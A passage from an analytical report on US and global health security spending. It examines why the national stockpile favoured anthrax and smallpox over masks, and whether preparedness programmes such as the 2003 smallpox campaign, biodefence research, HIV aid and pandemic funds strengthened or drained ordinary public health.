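This helps to explain why spending was narrow despite the stockpile's broad mission. Its managers could choose among all threats, but many of the products on offer came from a programme restricted to a short list. A disease that spreads naturally can be added to that list, as Ebola was, but Ebola was added as a threat to national security.

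### How officials chose, and the reviews they missed

Until 2016, PHEMCE experts reviewed the stockpile's contents every year. They ranked products on five weighted criteria:

- how critical a product was in emergency scenarios
- how flexible it was against other threats
- how well it worked
- how easy and cheap it was to maintain
- how easily people could use it

Of the five criteria, flexibility is the all-hazards one, and a mask that helps against any respiratory infection should score well on it. None of the criteria was about how likely the emergency was. Threat assessments influenced the recommended quantities, so officials may have considered probability at that stage. But as with the 15 national planning scenarios, a product could rank highly because it would be vital in an event that might never happen.

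HHS missed the next three reviews, for 2017, 2018 and 2019. ASPR had begun to reorganise PHEMCE, partly because its decisions took too long, and officials told GAO that nobody in the office was responsible for completing the reviews. Staff continued to buy supplies based on the 2016 recommendations and instructions from the Assistant Secretary who led the office. When ASPR resumed the reviews in 2020, PHEMCE was still not operating. ASPR raised the recommended quantities for three types of product that year and reversed the changes the next. CDC officials complained that the changes had no clear reason.

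The missed reviews were a serious management failure, but they probably contributed little to the mask shortage. Each review guided purchases about three years later, because federal budgets take that long to prepare. A 2017 review would have shaped spending in fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019, a few months before the pandemic. The completed reviews hadn't led to large mask purchases either. GAO found that most recommended products and quantities were the same in 2021 as in 2015. Officials said they kept the list stable on purpose, because manufacturers need to know what the government will buy.

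### What the stockpile bought

From fiscal 2015 to 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile, excluding COVID-19 relief. About $2.7 billion came from the stockpile's own budget, $1.5 billion from Project BioShield and $477 million from emergency funds for Ebola. Nearly $3.5 billion of the total went to anthrax and smallpox. The rest covered all other threats, including pandemic influenza, botulism, Ebola and related viruses, chemical weapons and nuclear attack.

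The anthrax figure is a little too high because it includes drugs that also treat plague and tularemia, and GAO could not separate the spending by disease. Correcting it would not increase the amount counted as pandemic spending, since plague and tularemia are also potential biological weapons.

Protective equipment received about $6 million, or 0.1 per cent. That money was apparently spent in fiscal 2020 or 2021, because GAO, which counted only purchases of at least $1 million, found none for protective equipment between 2015 and 2019. HHS spent $33 million on ventilators from 2015 to 2019.

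Stockpile officials gave GAO several reasons for the large share devoted to anthrax and smallpox. Both had been priorities for years, and products for them already existed, while those for many other threats were still in development. The government held some of these products in very large quantities. The products also expire, an anthrax vaccine after four years and a smallpox pill after seven.

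These reasons explain the share better than they justify it. Past priorities determined which products existed, and those products determined what officials bought, so an early decision about anthrax and smallpox could influence the budget long after anyone had last compared them with other threats.

### The cost of replacing what expires

A stockpiled product must be replaced as it expires, at a yearly cost of roughly the price of a full stock divided by its shelf life in years. Suppose each new product costs $200 million to stock and lasts four years. Replacing it then costs $50 million a year, and eight such products would use up an annual purchasing budget of $400 million. Adding a ninth, however useful, would require more money or a smaller stock of something else.

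Officials told GAO that replacing expired stock had for many years taken up much of the stockpile's budget and left little for additions. About a third of its spending in recent years went on storage, transport, staff and other costs besides products. The regular appropriation rose from $522 million in fiscal 2013 to $845 million in fiscal 2022. For 2022, the administration estimated that maintaining the inventory and taking over BARDA's newly finished products would cost $1.8 billion, about twice what Congress provided.

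HHS anticipated this. In its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget Fiscal Years 2017–2021*, it expected 12 products to move from BioShield to the stockpile by 2021, and warned that each would add to the country's preparedness but also to the later cost of maintaining it. An advisory group had similarly warned of "unfunded requirements" in 2013.

Separate budgets paid for development and upkeep, so BARDA could successfully develop a product that the stockpile couldn't pay to maintain. BioShield eased the problem by spending $257 million between fiscal 2015 and 2022 on eight products that the stockpile could not afford. That kept the products available but used development money for purchases.

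Several annual reviews proposed holding less anthrax vaccine to save money, and the 2015 review also proposed holding fewer antibiotics for anthrax. Officials evidently thought some of the anthrax stock was worth less than other things they could buy, at least when they had to choose.

### Depending on one supplier

In the 2016 review, officials named five products to buy first so that the factories making them would stay open. Four were for anthrax or smallpox, and one company made all four. HHS spent $1.7 billion on them from fiscal 2015 to 2021, more than a third of its spending on stockpile products.

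The company sold to some foreign governments, but in its financial filings it described the US government as its main customer. Other companies had little reason to develop a rival product for such a small market, and GAO notes that a lack of competition tends to raise drug prices. The government also depended on the company. If the government had stopped buying for a few years, the company might have closed its production line, and reopening it during an attack could take too long.

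So part of the $1.7 billion paid for the ability to make more. That capacity is valuable, but preserving it also gives officials a reason to keep buying from a company even when the stockpile needs other supplies more. Officials don't have the same reason to keep buying ordinary masks, because hospital orders keep those factories running in normal years.

Congress seems to have worried that products developed with BARDA's money had an advantage. In 2019 it required officials to consider every product equally, whether or not BARDA had supported it, and to explain how they would do so. ASPR left the explanation out of its next review. Officials said the older ranking process had treated products equally, but GAO found that the written procedures lacked the detail to confirm this. BARDA-supported products made up 66 per cent of spending, or $3.1 billion. That share doesn't establish favouritism,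 since BARDA exists to develop what the government has said it needs.

### Masks and ventilators before COVID-19

The stockpile did hold pandemic supplies, but ASPR officials told GAO that most of its protective equipment came from purchases made in response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. GAO found no significant purchases of such equipment in the five fiscal years before COVID-19, so the regular budget had not kept up the buying that H1N1 prompted.

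The table shows what the stockpile held in December 2019 and in February 2022, alongside the 90-day supply that officials set as a goal during the COVID-19 response.

| Item | December 2019 | February 2022 | 90-day goal | 2019 stock as share of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N95 respirators | 12.6m | 626m | 300m | 4% |
| Surgical masks | 30.8m | 412m | 400m | 8% |
| Gloves | 16.9m | 4,300m | 4,500m | 0.4% |
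| Gowns and coveralls | 4.8m | 79m | 265m | 2% |
| Ventilators | 19,000 | 158,000 | 168,000 | 11% |

Officials chose this goal during the pandemic, so it is a harsh standard for 2019. Even so, a stock of N95s equal to 4 per cent of a 90-day supply would last less than four days at that rate of use. State officials had expected more help than they got. ASPR officials answered that they had not designed the stockpile to supply every state through a long national emergency.

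This defence has some merit. With regular appropriations below $1 billion a year, the stockpile could hardly have supplied the whole country for months. It works best when an emergency strikes one region and the rest of the country can wait, but a pandemic strikes everywhere at once. The Secretary may also count on other sources of supply, and before 2020 hospitals could buy masks from ordinary distributors.

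But officials chose this design themselves, since Congress had asked for protection in any public health emergency and left the quantities to the Secretary. The law therefore doesn't explain why the stockpile held so few masks. Before the pandemic, experts had also questioned the emphasis on attacks. At HHS's request, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop in 2016 that reconsidered this emphasis. Some participants thought the stockpile's role was already too broad to be effective and needed a better focus, which might have meant fewer pandemic supplies.

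### The argument from missing markets

Officials have a better argument for spending heavily on anthrax and smallpox. The last natural case of smallpox was in 1977, so hardly anyone buys the vaccine in a normal year, and nobody will make it unless the government buys it. Most people now have no immunity to smallpox, so a release of the virus could be a catastrophe, and if no vaccine had been made, the government couldn't buy it quickly. Masks, by contrast, are widely sold in normal years and run short only when a pandemic begins.

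The same reasoning supported federal grants for nerve agent detectors. It shows that the government should pay for the first doses of smallpox vaccine, but not how many doses to buy or whether the last million are worth more than a million masks. The market for masks also fails when people need them most, because hospitals around the world try to buy them at the same time, which is why a reserve is valuable.

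Smallpox products have also had some dual use. The government distributed smallpox vaccine during the 2022 outbreak of monkeypox, a related virus. Anthrax supplies have had smaller uses, such as the antitoxin that helped a Louisiana patient in 2024 and the vaccine given to people who had handled infected cattle. These uses make the stock more valuable than a reserve against attacks alone, but they can't account for a three-quarters share.

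### Pandemic influenza had its own money

The stockpile's spending also gives a misleading picture of federal priorities as a whole. Anthrax and smallpox dominated it, but Congress funds pandemic influenza separately, through BARDA and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. For fiscal 2017 to 2021, HHS estimated spending of $4.3 billion on developing and buying medical countermeasures for pandemic influenza across four of its agencies and offices, more than the $2.0 billion for anthrax and $1.2 billion for smallpox combined.

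The estimate includes more than money Congress had already provided, because the 2020 and 2021 figures are what HHS officials calculated they needed, without weighing it against other priorities. More importantly, most of the money was for influenza vaccines, drugs, tests and factories. These are specific preparation, since an influenza vaccine doesn't protect people from a coronavirus. Masks are shared capacity, because they help against either virus and could be useful before anyone has identified it. So the country could spend heavily on preparing for an influenza pandemic and still lack the supplies that would work against a different one.

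It is hard to say whether spending on anthrax and smallpox displaced masks. Officials told GAO that this spending, along with the need to replace old stock and keep factories open, left them little flexibility, which is fairly direct evidence that it crowded out other purchases. But the stockpile held less than the recommended quantity of most products, so officials with more money might have bought botulism antitoxin or radiation drugs instead of masks.

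If an N95 mask cost $1 before the pandemic, raising the stock from 12.6 million to 300 million would have cost roughly $287 million, or 8 per cent of what HHS spent on anthrax and smallpox over seven years. Storage and replacement would have added to that. The actual spending was a misallocation only if the least useful 8 per cent of those purchases prevented less expected harm than the masks would have.

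That seems likely. Pandemics had struck several times from 1918 to 2009, so their probability was much less uncertain than that of a smallpox attack, and officials had themselves proposed cutting the anthrax stock. But hindsight makes the case look easier than it was, and nobody has published an estimate of the harm that the last doses of either product would prevent. HHS did not make the comparison easy, because in the 2020 and 2021 reviews ASPR listed every shortage without ranking them or estimating the cost of filling each one.

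### Keeping up the supplies bought for COVID-19

In fiscal 2020 and 2021, ASPR spent $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief money on supplies for the stockpile, including about $5.5 billion on protective equipment and ventilators. By February 2022 the stockpile held 50 times as many N95s as in 2019, and the White House had begun giving 400 million of them to the public.

Like the vaccines, these supplies cost money to keep usable. In 2022 ASPR expected to pay $111 million a year to store and service its ventilators, several times what HHS had spent on buying ventilators in the five years before the pandemic. Masks also expire. Selling old masks to hospitals and buying new ones would make sense, but officials told GAO they had no legal authority to sell anything from the stockpile and had asked Congress for it.

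In its latest five-year budget, published in July 2026, ASPR now ranks emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as the highest priorities for medical countermeasures. The stockpile's purchases have changed less. The table groups these purchases by threat and leaves out operating costs.

| Stockpile purchases | 2025, enacted | 2026, requested | Need, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
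| Anthrax and smallpox | $282m | $216m | $2,615m |
| Radiation and nuclear | $8m | $51m | $823m |
| Influenza antivirals | $24m | $0 | $582m |
| Ebola | $0 | $0 | $549m |
| Botulism | $62m | $10m | $276m |
| Chemical | $59m | $30m | $252m |
| Other antibiotics and general supplies | $40m | $44m | $483m |
| Anthrax and smallpox share | 59% | 62% | 47% |

These shares aren't directly comparable with GAO's three-quarters figure, which included BioShield purchases. The budget has no separate line for masks, which may fall under general supplies or under "sustainment", a category that received $352 million in 2025 and that ASPR does not divide by threat.

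The anthrax and smallpox share would fall below half if spending matched the stated need, but the need figures are estimates of what officials would like to spend. If the stockpile's budget stays at the level requested for 2026, it will receive about $4.0 billion over the five years, compared with a stated need of $8.2 billion. Replacement costs make the gap harder to close. ASPR estimates that replacing products first bought through BioShield would cost $126 million in 2025 and $947 million in 2029. The 2029 cost is more than the whole stockpile budget requested for 2026. All of those products are for anthrax, smallpox, botulism, Ebola or radiation.

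The same caution applies to ASPR's budget for medical countermeasures as a whole. Officials put the five-year need across all the agencies involved at $66.9 billion, about half of which would go unfunded if spending stayed flat. Pandemic influenza accounts for $15.7 billion, more than any other single threat. But about 93 per cent of that $15.7 billion falls in 2027 to 2029, the years for which officials estimated needs without a budget limit. In 2025 pandemic influenza received about $640 million, and anthrax and smallpox about $500 million.

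BARDA has moved further from anthrax and smallpox than the stockpile has. In 2025, BioShield spent only about a quarter of its money on those two diseases, and more on Ebola and related viruses, radiation, burns and antibiotics combined. BARDA also runs a programme against "Disease X", an outbreak that nobody has yet identified, and invests in tests and vaccine methods that it could adapt to a new virus. If these methods work, the government may need to store less of each vaccine. Until then, each new product BARDA finishes will add to the stockpile's replacement costs.

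ASPR plans to give priority to products without a commercial market and to help states build their own reserves, in line with President Trump's March 2025 order on state and local preparedness. That would leave states with more of the responsibility for masks. Kuiken and Gottron note that, as of 2023, no law required states to keep a medical stockpile, though Congress had started a pilot programme to help them. A state reserve could cover the first weeks of a pandemic, but after that states would be bidding against one another for the same masks unless the federal government had also kept some.

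## Whether health security programmes strengthen or drain ordinary public health

Health security is the field of policy that treats outbreaks as threats to national or international security. Stockpiling masks and vaccines mainly takes money, but most other health security work needs trained people to find cases, test samples and trace contacts. A legislature can approve funding quickly, but a health department may need a year to hire an epidemiologist. A programme against a feared disease can therefore strengthen ordinary public health by paying for staff and laboratories that also deal with diseases such as measles, or drain it by moving existing staff away from that work.

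Whether an observer sees a drain or a benefit can depend on timing. Suppose a county has 20 public health nurses, and a new federal programme needs five of them immediately but pays for six more. The county's ordinary clinics have 15 nurses until it hires the six, and 21 afterwards. A visitor in the first year would report a drain, while one in the third year would report a small benefit, provided that federal funding had continued.

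### From a list of diseases to a test for emergencies

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, once required governments to report only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. So governments did not have to report SARS when it emerged in China in late 2002. In 2005 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) replaced the list with a general test, which took effect in 2007 and also covers chemical and radiological events.

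Under the new rules, a government that detects a possible emergency asks four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. WHO's director-general then decides, with advice from an expert committee, whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". Governments must always report four diseases: smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, and new types of human influenza. The regulations also required every country to build the capacity to detect and respond to emergencies by 2012, but most missed the deadline.

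Critics objected that this system catered to rich countries' fears. Malaria that kills hundreds of children a year in one district may get only one yes, because it is serious but neither unexpected nor likely to disrupt trade, while a single case of unexplained haemorrhagic fever near an international airport could get four. The political scientist Simon Rushton argued in *Global Health Security: Security for Whom? Security from What?* (2011) that the system mostly protected Western states by containing diseases that might reach them. Poor countries also had to pay for much of their own surveillance, because the regulations widened their duties without creating a fund.

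Indonesia acted on a similar complaint in 2007, when it stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO. Its government objected that foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford.

The critics are right about what sets off an international alarm, but the capacity the regulations require can have other uses. A laboratory that confirms Ebola cases can often test for measles as well. Poor countries also suffer in pandemics. The value of surveillance against ordinary disease depends on who pays for it and what else its staff have time to do.

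### The smallpox vaccination campaign of 2003

President Bush announced a national smallpox vaccination campaign in December 2002, shortly before the war in Iraq. Smallpox no longer existed in nature, but officials feared that terrorists or a hostile government might have obtained the virus. They planned to vaccinate 500,000 health workers within 30 days of 24 January 2003, and then up to ten million more health workers, police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews.

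Few people volunteered. After ten weeks, health departments had vaccinated 31,297 people, about 6 per cent of the first target, according to GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003). By June the civilian total was 37,608, according to California Healthline's *Federal Smallpox Vaccination Programs at Near 'Halt'*, and it never reached 40,000. The armed forces had vaccinated 454,856 people by June, so a vaccine shortage was not the obstacle.

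The target had little basis. In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers had recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people. By October they had accepted 500,000, which their chair called a "back-of-the-envelope" figure: roughly 100 workers at each of about 5,100 hospitals. *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, the Institute of Medicine's review of the campaign for CDC, found that the government never properly explained why it needed so many. CDC later said that 50,000 might be enough. The campaign got about three-quarters of that number of volunteers, after asking health departments to organise for 500,000.

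Volunteers had reason to hesitate. In the 1960s, for every million people vaccinated for the first time, between 14 and 52 had life-threatening reactions and one or two died. At those rates, vaccinating ten million people would cause 140 to 520 such reactions and 10 to 20 deaths. If the campaign would save 10,000 lives in an attack, it would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, when the chance of an attack during the years the vaccine lasts was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. But nobody would give the volunteers a probability. The advisers' chair said only that officials had described the risk as "low but not zero".

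That calculation leaves out the work that health departments set aside. In a March 2003 survey, 79 per cent of local health agencies said that smallpox work had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. The Institute of Medicine also lists departments that delayed childhood immunisations, cancelled family planning clinics, or cut tobacco control and services for mothers and children. One county had to fight a tuberculosis outbreak while the smallpox campaign and budget cuts strained its staff.

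These reports came from the agencies themselves, and a recession was forcing many states to cut health spending anyway. Nobody measured how many children missed a vaccine because of smallpox work. Still, the agencies had little reason to exaggerate harm to their bioterrorism plans, and smallpox work could plausibly displace childhood vaccination when the same nurses do both.

Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004), in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness*, went much further, arguing that preparing for bioterrorism had caused deaths and illness and wasted public health resources "without evidence of benefit". Several people had died after smallpox vaccination, though investigators could not firmly attribute some deaths from heart attacks to the vaccine. They also warned that having more laboratories working on dangerous pathogens creates more chances of an accident or theft, and noted that investigators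 had linked the anthrax in the 2001 letters to US military laboratories.

Their case against the smallpox campaign is strong, and the Institute of Medicine shared their complaint that the government had not explained the threat. Their wider claim that preparedness programmes had brought no benefit is harder to defend, because states were spending most of the money on things other than smallpox vaccine.

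### What the bioterrorism grants built

Congress gave the CDC $940 million in fiscal 2002 and $870 million in 2003 for state and local preparedness, according to the Trust for America's Health, a public health advocacy group. Many departments needed basic equipment, and doctors in Illinois still reported outbreaks by telephone or post.

For *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States*, Markowitz and Rosner (2004) interviewed state officials about the first two years. Colorado used the money to hire 14 epidemiologists. Virginia created 138 posts, and the official it hired to prepare for bioterrorism was soon preparing for all hazards. In North Dakota, which had suffered severe floods in the 1990s, a budget official said the state had gained epidemiologists and laboratory equipment without any drain on resources.

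Other officials described both gains and losses. Kentucky's health commissioner said the state could now reach every local health department at any hour, but bioterrorism work had taken energy away from routine monitoring. Ohio used bioterrorism money to rehire some laid-off staff. This kept their skills in the department, but it meant that part of the federal grant made up for state cuts instead of expanding the state's work.

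Hiring was a problem almost everywhere. "You don't create epidemiologists overnight," said Mary Selecky, who ran Washington State's health department. She also wondered whether the money would last once news coverage faded. Markowitz and Rosner's interviewees were mostly officials whose agencies received the grants, so they may have overstated the benefits. But they also complained freely, more often about staff time than about lost appropriations.

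Staiti, Katz and Hoadley visited 12 communities for *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* (2003) and found early benefits, including stronger public health infrastructure. The Institute of Medicine cites the same study among its evidence that smallpox work disrupted routine services. These accounts can both be true, since a grant programme could improve a department's laboratories while an urgent federal campaign leaves fewer nurses in its clinics.

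Real outbreaks soon provided a better test than interviews. *Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, GAO's April 2003 testimony to Congress, reported that preparing for bioterrorism had improved health departments' ability to respond to SARS, although gaps remained. SARS was an easy test, however, because the United States had only eight confirmed cases.

HHS also paid RAND, a research organisation, to study how health departments in seven states had handled SARS, West Nile virus, monkeypox and hepatitis A. The lessons in its 2005 report included the limited impact of exercises and drills and the importance of learning from actual outbreaks. In the Israeli hospitals, by contrast, good drills for one emergency were associated with better inspection scores for others. Doing well in an inspection may require different things from handling an outbreak well.

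Preparing for anthrax gives health departments laboratories they can also use for West Nile virus, but it does little to control the mosquitoes that carry the virus. For West Nile, health departments needed entomologists and mosquito control as well as laboratories and disease investigators.

The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 was a much larger emergency. Health departments tested samples and distributed vaccine using laboratories, staff and plans that preparedness grants had supported. But Congress also sent state and local departments more than $1 billion in emergency money, so it's hard to separate the effects of years of preparation from those of the extra money. None of these outbreaks had a comparison group of states without grants.

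### The dispute over biodefence research

In March 2005, 758 microbiologists complained to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), in an open letter in *Science*, that research on biological weapons was taking money from research on more important diseases. They calculated that grants to study microorganisms used in basic research and unrelated to biodefence had fallen by 41 per cent since 2001 (UCSF, 2005). Federal funds for research on bacteria such as anthrax had risen fifteenfold, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. Seventy-seven scientists employed by NIH later joined the criticism, according to The Scientist's *NIH scientists criticize agency*.

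The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that ran the biodefence programme, replied within two weeks. Figures in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) show both kinds of research growing. The table covers NIAID's main research project grants, and the 2005 figures are estimates.

| Fiscal year | Non-biodefence grants | Money for them | Biodefence grants | Money for them |
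|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3,242 | $1,324m | 95 | $27m |
| 2003 | 3,478 | $1,483m | 491 | $205m |
| 2005 | 3,280 | $1,622m | 887 | $484m |

Between 2003 and 2005, the number of non-biodefence grants fell by 6 per cent while their total funding rose by 9 per cent. NIAID attributed the drop in grants to the rising cost of each one and a budget that had nearly stopped growing. It also said that the $1.5 billion Congress added for biodefence in 2003 would otherwise have gone to another department, which might have spent less of it on academic microbiologists.

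NIAID found real faults in the microbiologists' method. They had counted grants that went through four review panels, when as many as 30 panels handled applications in the field. They had also compared a period of 60 months with one of 52. Correcting only for the shorter period would reduce a 41 per cent fall to about 32 per cent:

1 − 0.59 × (60 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.32

So money for non-biodefence research as a whole did not fall. The microbiologists may still have been right about the bacteria and yeasts used to study basic biology, since research on those could have lost grants while research on HIV and tuberculosis gained them. NIAID answered that grants for bacterial physiology had risen, but its count seems to include work on biodefence organisms.

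The label "biodefence" also makes the shift towards anthrax look larger than it was. NIAID used the money for research on more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and *Salmonella*. Its spending on *Salmonella* research more than tripled between 2000 and 2004. Before 2003, the general microbiology budget had paid for some research on anthrax and plague, and moving that research to the biodefence budget freed money for other grants.

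If biodefence drained anything from ordinary public health, it was probably researchers. When asked whether scientists were leaving other fields for biodefence, NIAID did not deny it and said they were still adding to general knowledge of infectious disease. That is true, but it would not reassure someone who thought they should spend more time on tuberculosis.

### Whether aid for HIV displaced other health aid

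Donors' spending on HIV is a much larger test case. HIV was killing about two million people a year in the mid-2000s, so it was not a rare threat like smallpox. But donors gave so much more money to HIV than to other diseases that people working on family planning, malaria and general health services feared it was drawing resources away from their own work.

In *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (2008), the policy scholar Jeremy Shiffman compared donor funding from 1992 to 2005 for HIV, population programmes, health systems and other infectious diseases. He found several signs that HIV funding had displaced other aid. HIV's share of health aid had grown quickly, aid for population programmes had stagnated, and in some African countries HIV aid matched or exceeded the government's whole health budget. But total aid for health and population had quadrupled,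 so some other causes also received more. He concluded that displacement had probably happened, but that the growth in total aid had softened it.

Whether HIV programmes drained money from other health services depends heavily on how much total health aid grew. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* gives HIV's share of global health aid as just over 3 per cent in 1990 and either 23 or 47 per cent in 2007, depending on the data source. If total aid had risen from 100 to 400 while HIV's share rose from 3 to 47 per cent, aid for everything else would still have more than doubled, from 97 to 212. If HIV's share had risen to only 23 per cent, aid for everything else would have tripled.

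Nobody can observe what donors would have done without HIV. They might have given the same total and spent it on clinics, or they might have given far less, since fear of AIDS was one reason health aid grew so fast. *'Show me the money'*, a later study of US aid from 1995 to 2019, found that HIV funding rose with the total and might therefore have been additional. Health systems and reproductive health received smaller shares of that growing total.

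The evidence of misallocation is stronger for individual countries. The same study cites Rwanda, where about 3 per cent of people had HIV. Donors spent $47 million on HIV and $18 million on malaria, then the country's leading cause of illness and death. A Rwandan government report called this "a gross misallocation of resources". HIV treatment costs more per patient and lasts for life, so equal need would not justify equal budgets. But bed nets are cheap and save many lives, so moving some of the money to malaria would plausibly have reduced deaths.

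Officials and donors in several countries made similar complaints in interviews for *How countries cope with competing demands and expectations*. One aid official in Ghana said that HIV money was "dwarfing all kinds of other things". *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* traces the strongest version of the complaint, that HIV programmes undermined the health systems around them, to critics such as Roger England. People working on HIV often replied that their programmes strengthened those systems. As with the US grants, a new clinic can do both, by training nurses and by hiring them away from a nearby hospital.

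### Nigeria's polio centre and Ebola

Nigeria is the clearest case of a programme against one disease helping to stop another. In October 2012 it opened an emergency operations centre to run its polio campaign, with clear lines of responsibility and up-to-date data on each district. Seven states later opened their own. According to *The role of polio emergency operations centers*, wild polio cases fell from 122 in 2012 to none in 2015.

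On 20 July 2014, a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of 21 million people. He potentially exposed 72 people at the airport and the hospital that admitted him (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014, *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*). Three days later the health ministry began organising a response, and soon brought in leaders and staff from the polio programme to run it.

Polio work had given these people the right skills. They knew how to send teams from house to house, check each day which visits they had missed, and make ministries and foreign agencies work from one plan. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of CDC's part in the epidemic, reports that the response identified more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 home visits to check them for symptoms. It also trained 2,300 health workers and opened an Ebola treatment unit within 14 days.

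The disease spread to a second city, Port Harcourt, but Nigeria had only 20 cases and eight deaths, according to *Infectious disease outbreak preparedness and response in Nigeria*. WHO declared the country free of Ebola on 20 October, three months after the traveller landed.

Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola*, credit the polio programme with speeding up Nigeria's response. Most of them worked for WHO, which had helped run that programme, so they were partly judging their own work. Nigeria had other advantages. It had to contain one known introduction of the virus, whereas Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone had faced an epidemic that spread for months before anyone identified it. CDC also sent experts to Nigeria and helped mobilise 40 Nigerian doctors it had trained in field epidemiology.

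Even so, recruiting and organising a new workforce of that quality in a few days would have been hard. Nigeria borrowed one from its polio campaign for three months. This could have weakened the campaign, but there is no sign that the Ebola response caused the undetected spread of polio that investigators found in 2016, which was in areas of the north-east that an insurgency had cut off.

The Nigerian and American cases differ in what the first programme had built before the second threat arrived. Nigeria's polio staff were already working in the field every day, on a disease that was still paralysing children. In the US smallpox campaign, health departments were asked to start something new within weeks, for a disease that nobody had. A programme that is used daily keeps its staff in practice. Local fire departments made a similar argument in defence of dual-use equipment.

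### The price of preparing for the next pandemic

After COVID-19, donors created the Pandemic Fund, a separate fund for pandemic preparedness hosted by the World Bank. It opened in November 2022, and its first round of grants gave $338 million to projects in 37 countries, an average of about $9 million per country. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that the world should spend about $31 billion a year on preparedness, including $10.5 billion in additional international aid. Several more rounds of the same size would still total much less than one year of that additional aid.

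REPPARE (Re-Evaluating the Pandemic Preparedness and Response agenda), a research group at the University of Leeds, has attacked these estimates. REPPARE's *The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness* compares the $10.5 billion with actual aid of $1.1 billion for tuberculosis in 2022 and $2.4 billion for malaria in 2021. The $10.5 billion would equal 27 per cent of the total against which REPPARE measures all these sums. If donors took it from a fixed health aid budget, they would have to cut everything else by more than a quarter.

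The Brownstone Institute, a US think tank that campaigned against COVID-19 lockdowns, funded that work. This is relevant to judging the work, but it doesn't settle the argument. Garrett Wallace Brown, who leads the group, had earlier studied preparedness costs with British public money, in a project meant to provide evidence for WHO and the G20 group of large economies. That project led to the University of Leeds' *Financing for future pandemics* (2023).

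REPPARE is right that baseline spending data are poor. Few low-income countries know how much they already spend on preparedness, partly because the same laboratory handles both routine testing and outbreaks, which makes its costs hard to divide. Without a baseline, nobody can say with confidence how large the funding gap is.

The group is also right that the benefits depend on uncertain forecasts. REPPARE's *When Models and Reality Clash* (2024), written for New Zealand's COVID-19 inquiry, argued that one influential model had greatly overestimated average yearly deaths from epidemics. The paper also said that spending on preparedness "inevitably" takes emphasis from other health priorities, which is too strong. Biodefence money did not reduce NIAID's other budgets, and HIV aid grew alongside aid for several other causes.

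A rough calculation shows that whether health security spending pays for itself depends on how often pandemics occur and how much of the loss it prevents. Shahid et al. (2024) cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that COVID-19 would cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion from 2020 to 2024. If a pandemic that costly came once a century, the expected loss would be $138 billion a year, and spending $31 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented 22 per cent of that loss. If such pandemics came every 50 years, it would have to prevent only 11 per cent. Including the value of lives would lower both thresholds.

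There is little evidence on whether the proposed spending would prevent even 11 per cent of the loss. The United States came first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, a ranking of countries' preparedness, and then lost more than a million people to COVID-19. A programme might also pay for itself and still save fewer lives than the same money spent on malaria.

REPPARE continued its criticism in *The current pandemic preparedness agenda risks equity and public health outcomes* (2026), which adds the more than $10 billion a year that WHO and the World Bank want for "One Health", covering diseases that pass between animals and people. The paper calls the proposed spending a diversion of resources at a time when funds are short. The shortage strengthens its case, because Shiffman thought that growth in total aid had protected other causes from losing money to HIV, and donors have since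 cut health aid.

### The Pandemic Agreement and the US withdrawal

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions. It is meant to address the complaint Indonesia made in 2007. Countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens quickly, and in return participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The members left the details of this exchange to an annex, and governments cannot sign the agreement until the members have adopted the annex.

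If the exchange works, poor countries will get vaccines in a future pandemic in return for the surveillance they provide, but that won't help them pay nurses this year. The agreement calls for countries to strengthen their health systems but commits no particular sum to help them do it, which repeats a weakness of the 2005 regulations.

The United States took no part in the vote. President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from WHO on 20 January 2025, which took effect a year later. In September 2025 the State Department published its *America First Global Health Strategy*, whose first aim is to stop outbreaks abroad before they reach Americans. Critics of the International Health Regulations had said for years that this was health security's real purpose.

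The strategy could still help ordinary public health. The department criticised aid programmes for spending too much on overheads and for running supply and data systems parallel to those of national governments. HIV aid drew the same complaints. The department promised to keep paying for frontline health workers and for medical supplies in the main disease programmes during fiscal 2026, while negotiating agreements for recipient governments to gradually take over the costs.

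Much depends on whether governments can afford to fund routine care. An outbreak warning system needs a laboratory and a way to get samples there, and donors who fear a pandemic have good reason to pay for both. It also needs a health worker in a district clinic to notice that a fever is unusual. In most weeks that person treats malaria and vaccinates children, and if nobody pays for that work, they may not be there when an outbreak begins.

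## Why one threat and not another takes over a shared agenda

Natural disasters came to dominate FEMA after 1993, and terrorism came to dominate US federal preparedness grants after 2001. Since the first shift favoured a common threat and the second a frightening one, neither frequency nor fear alone seems to explain which threat takes over a shared agenda.

A threat can capture a shared agenda because of sudden events, news coverage, votes, the appeal of new programmes, or the strength of the organisations behind it. Most of these causes can favour either kind of threat.

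### Sudden events

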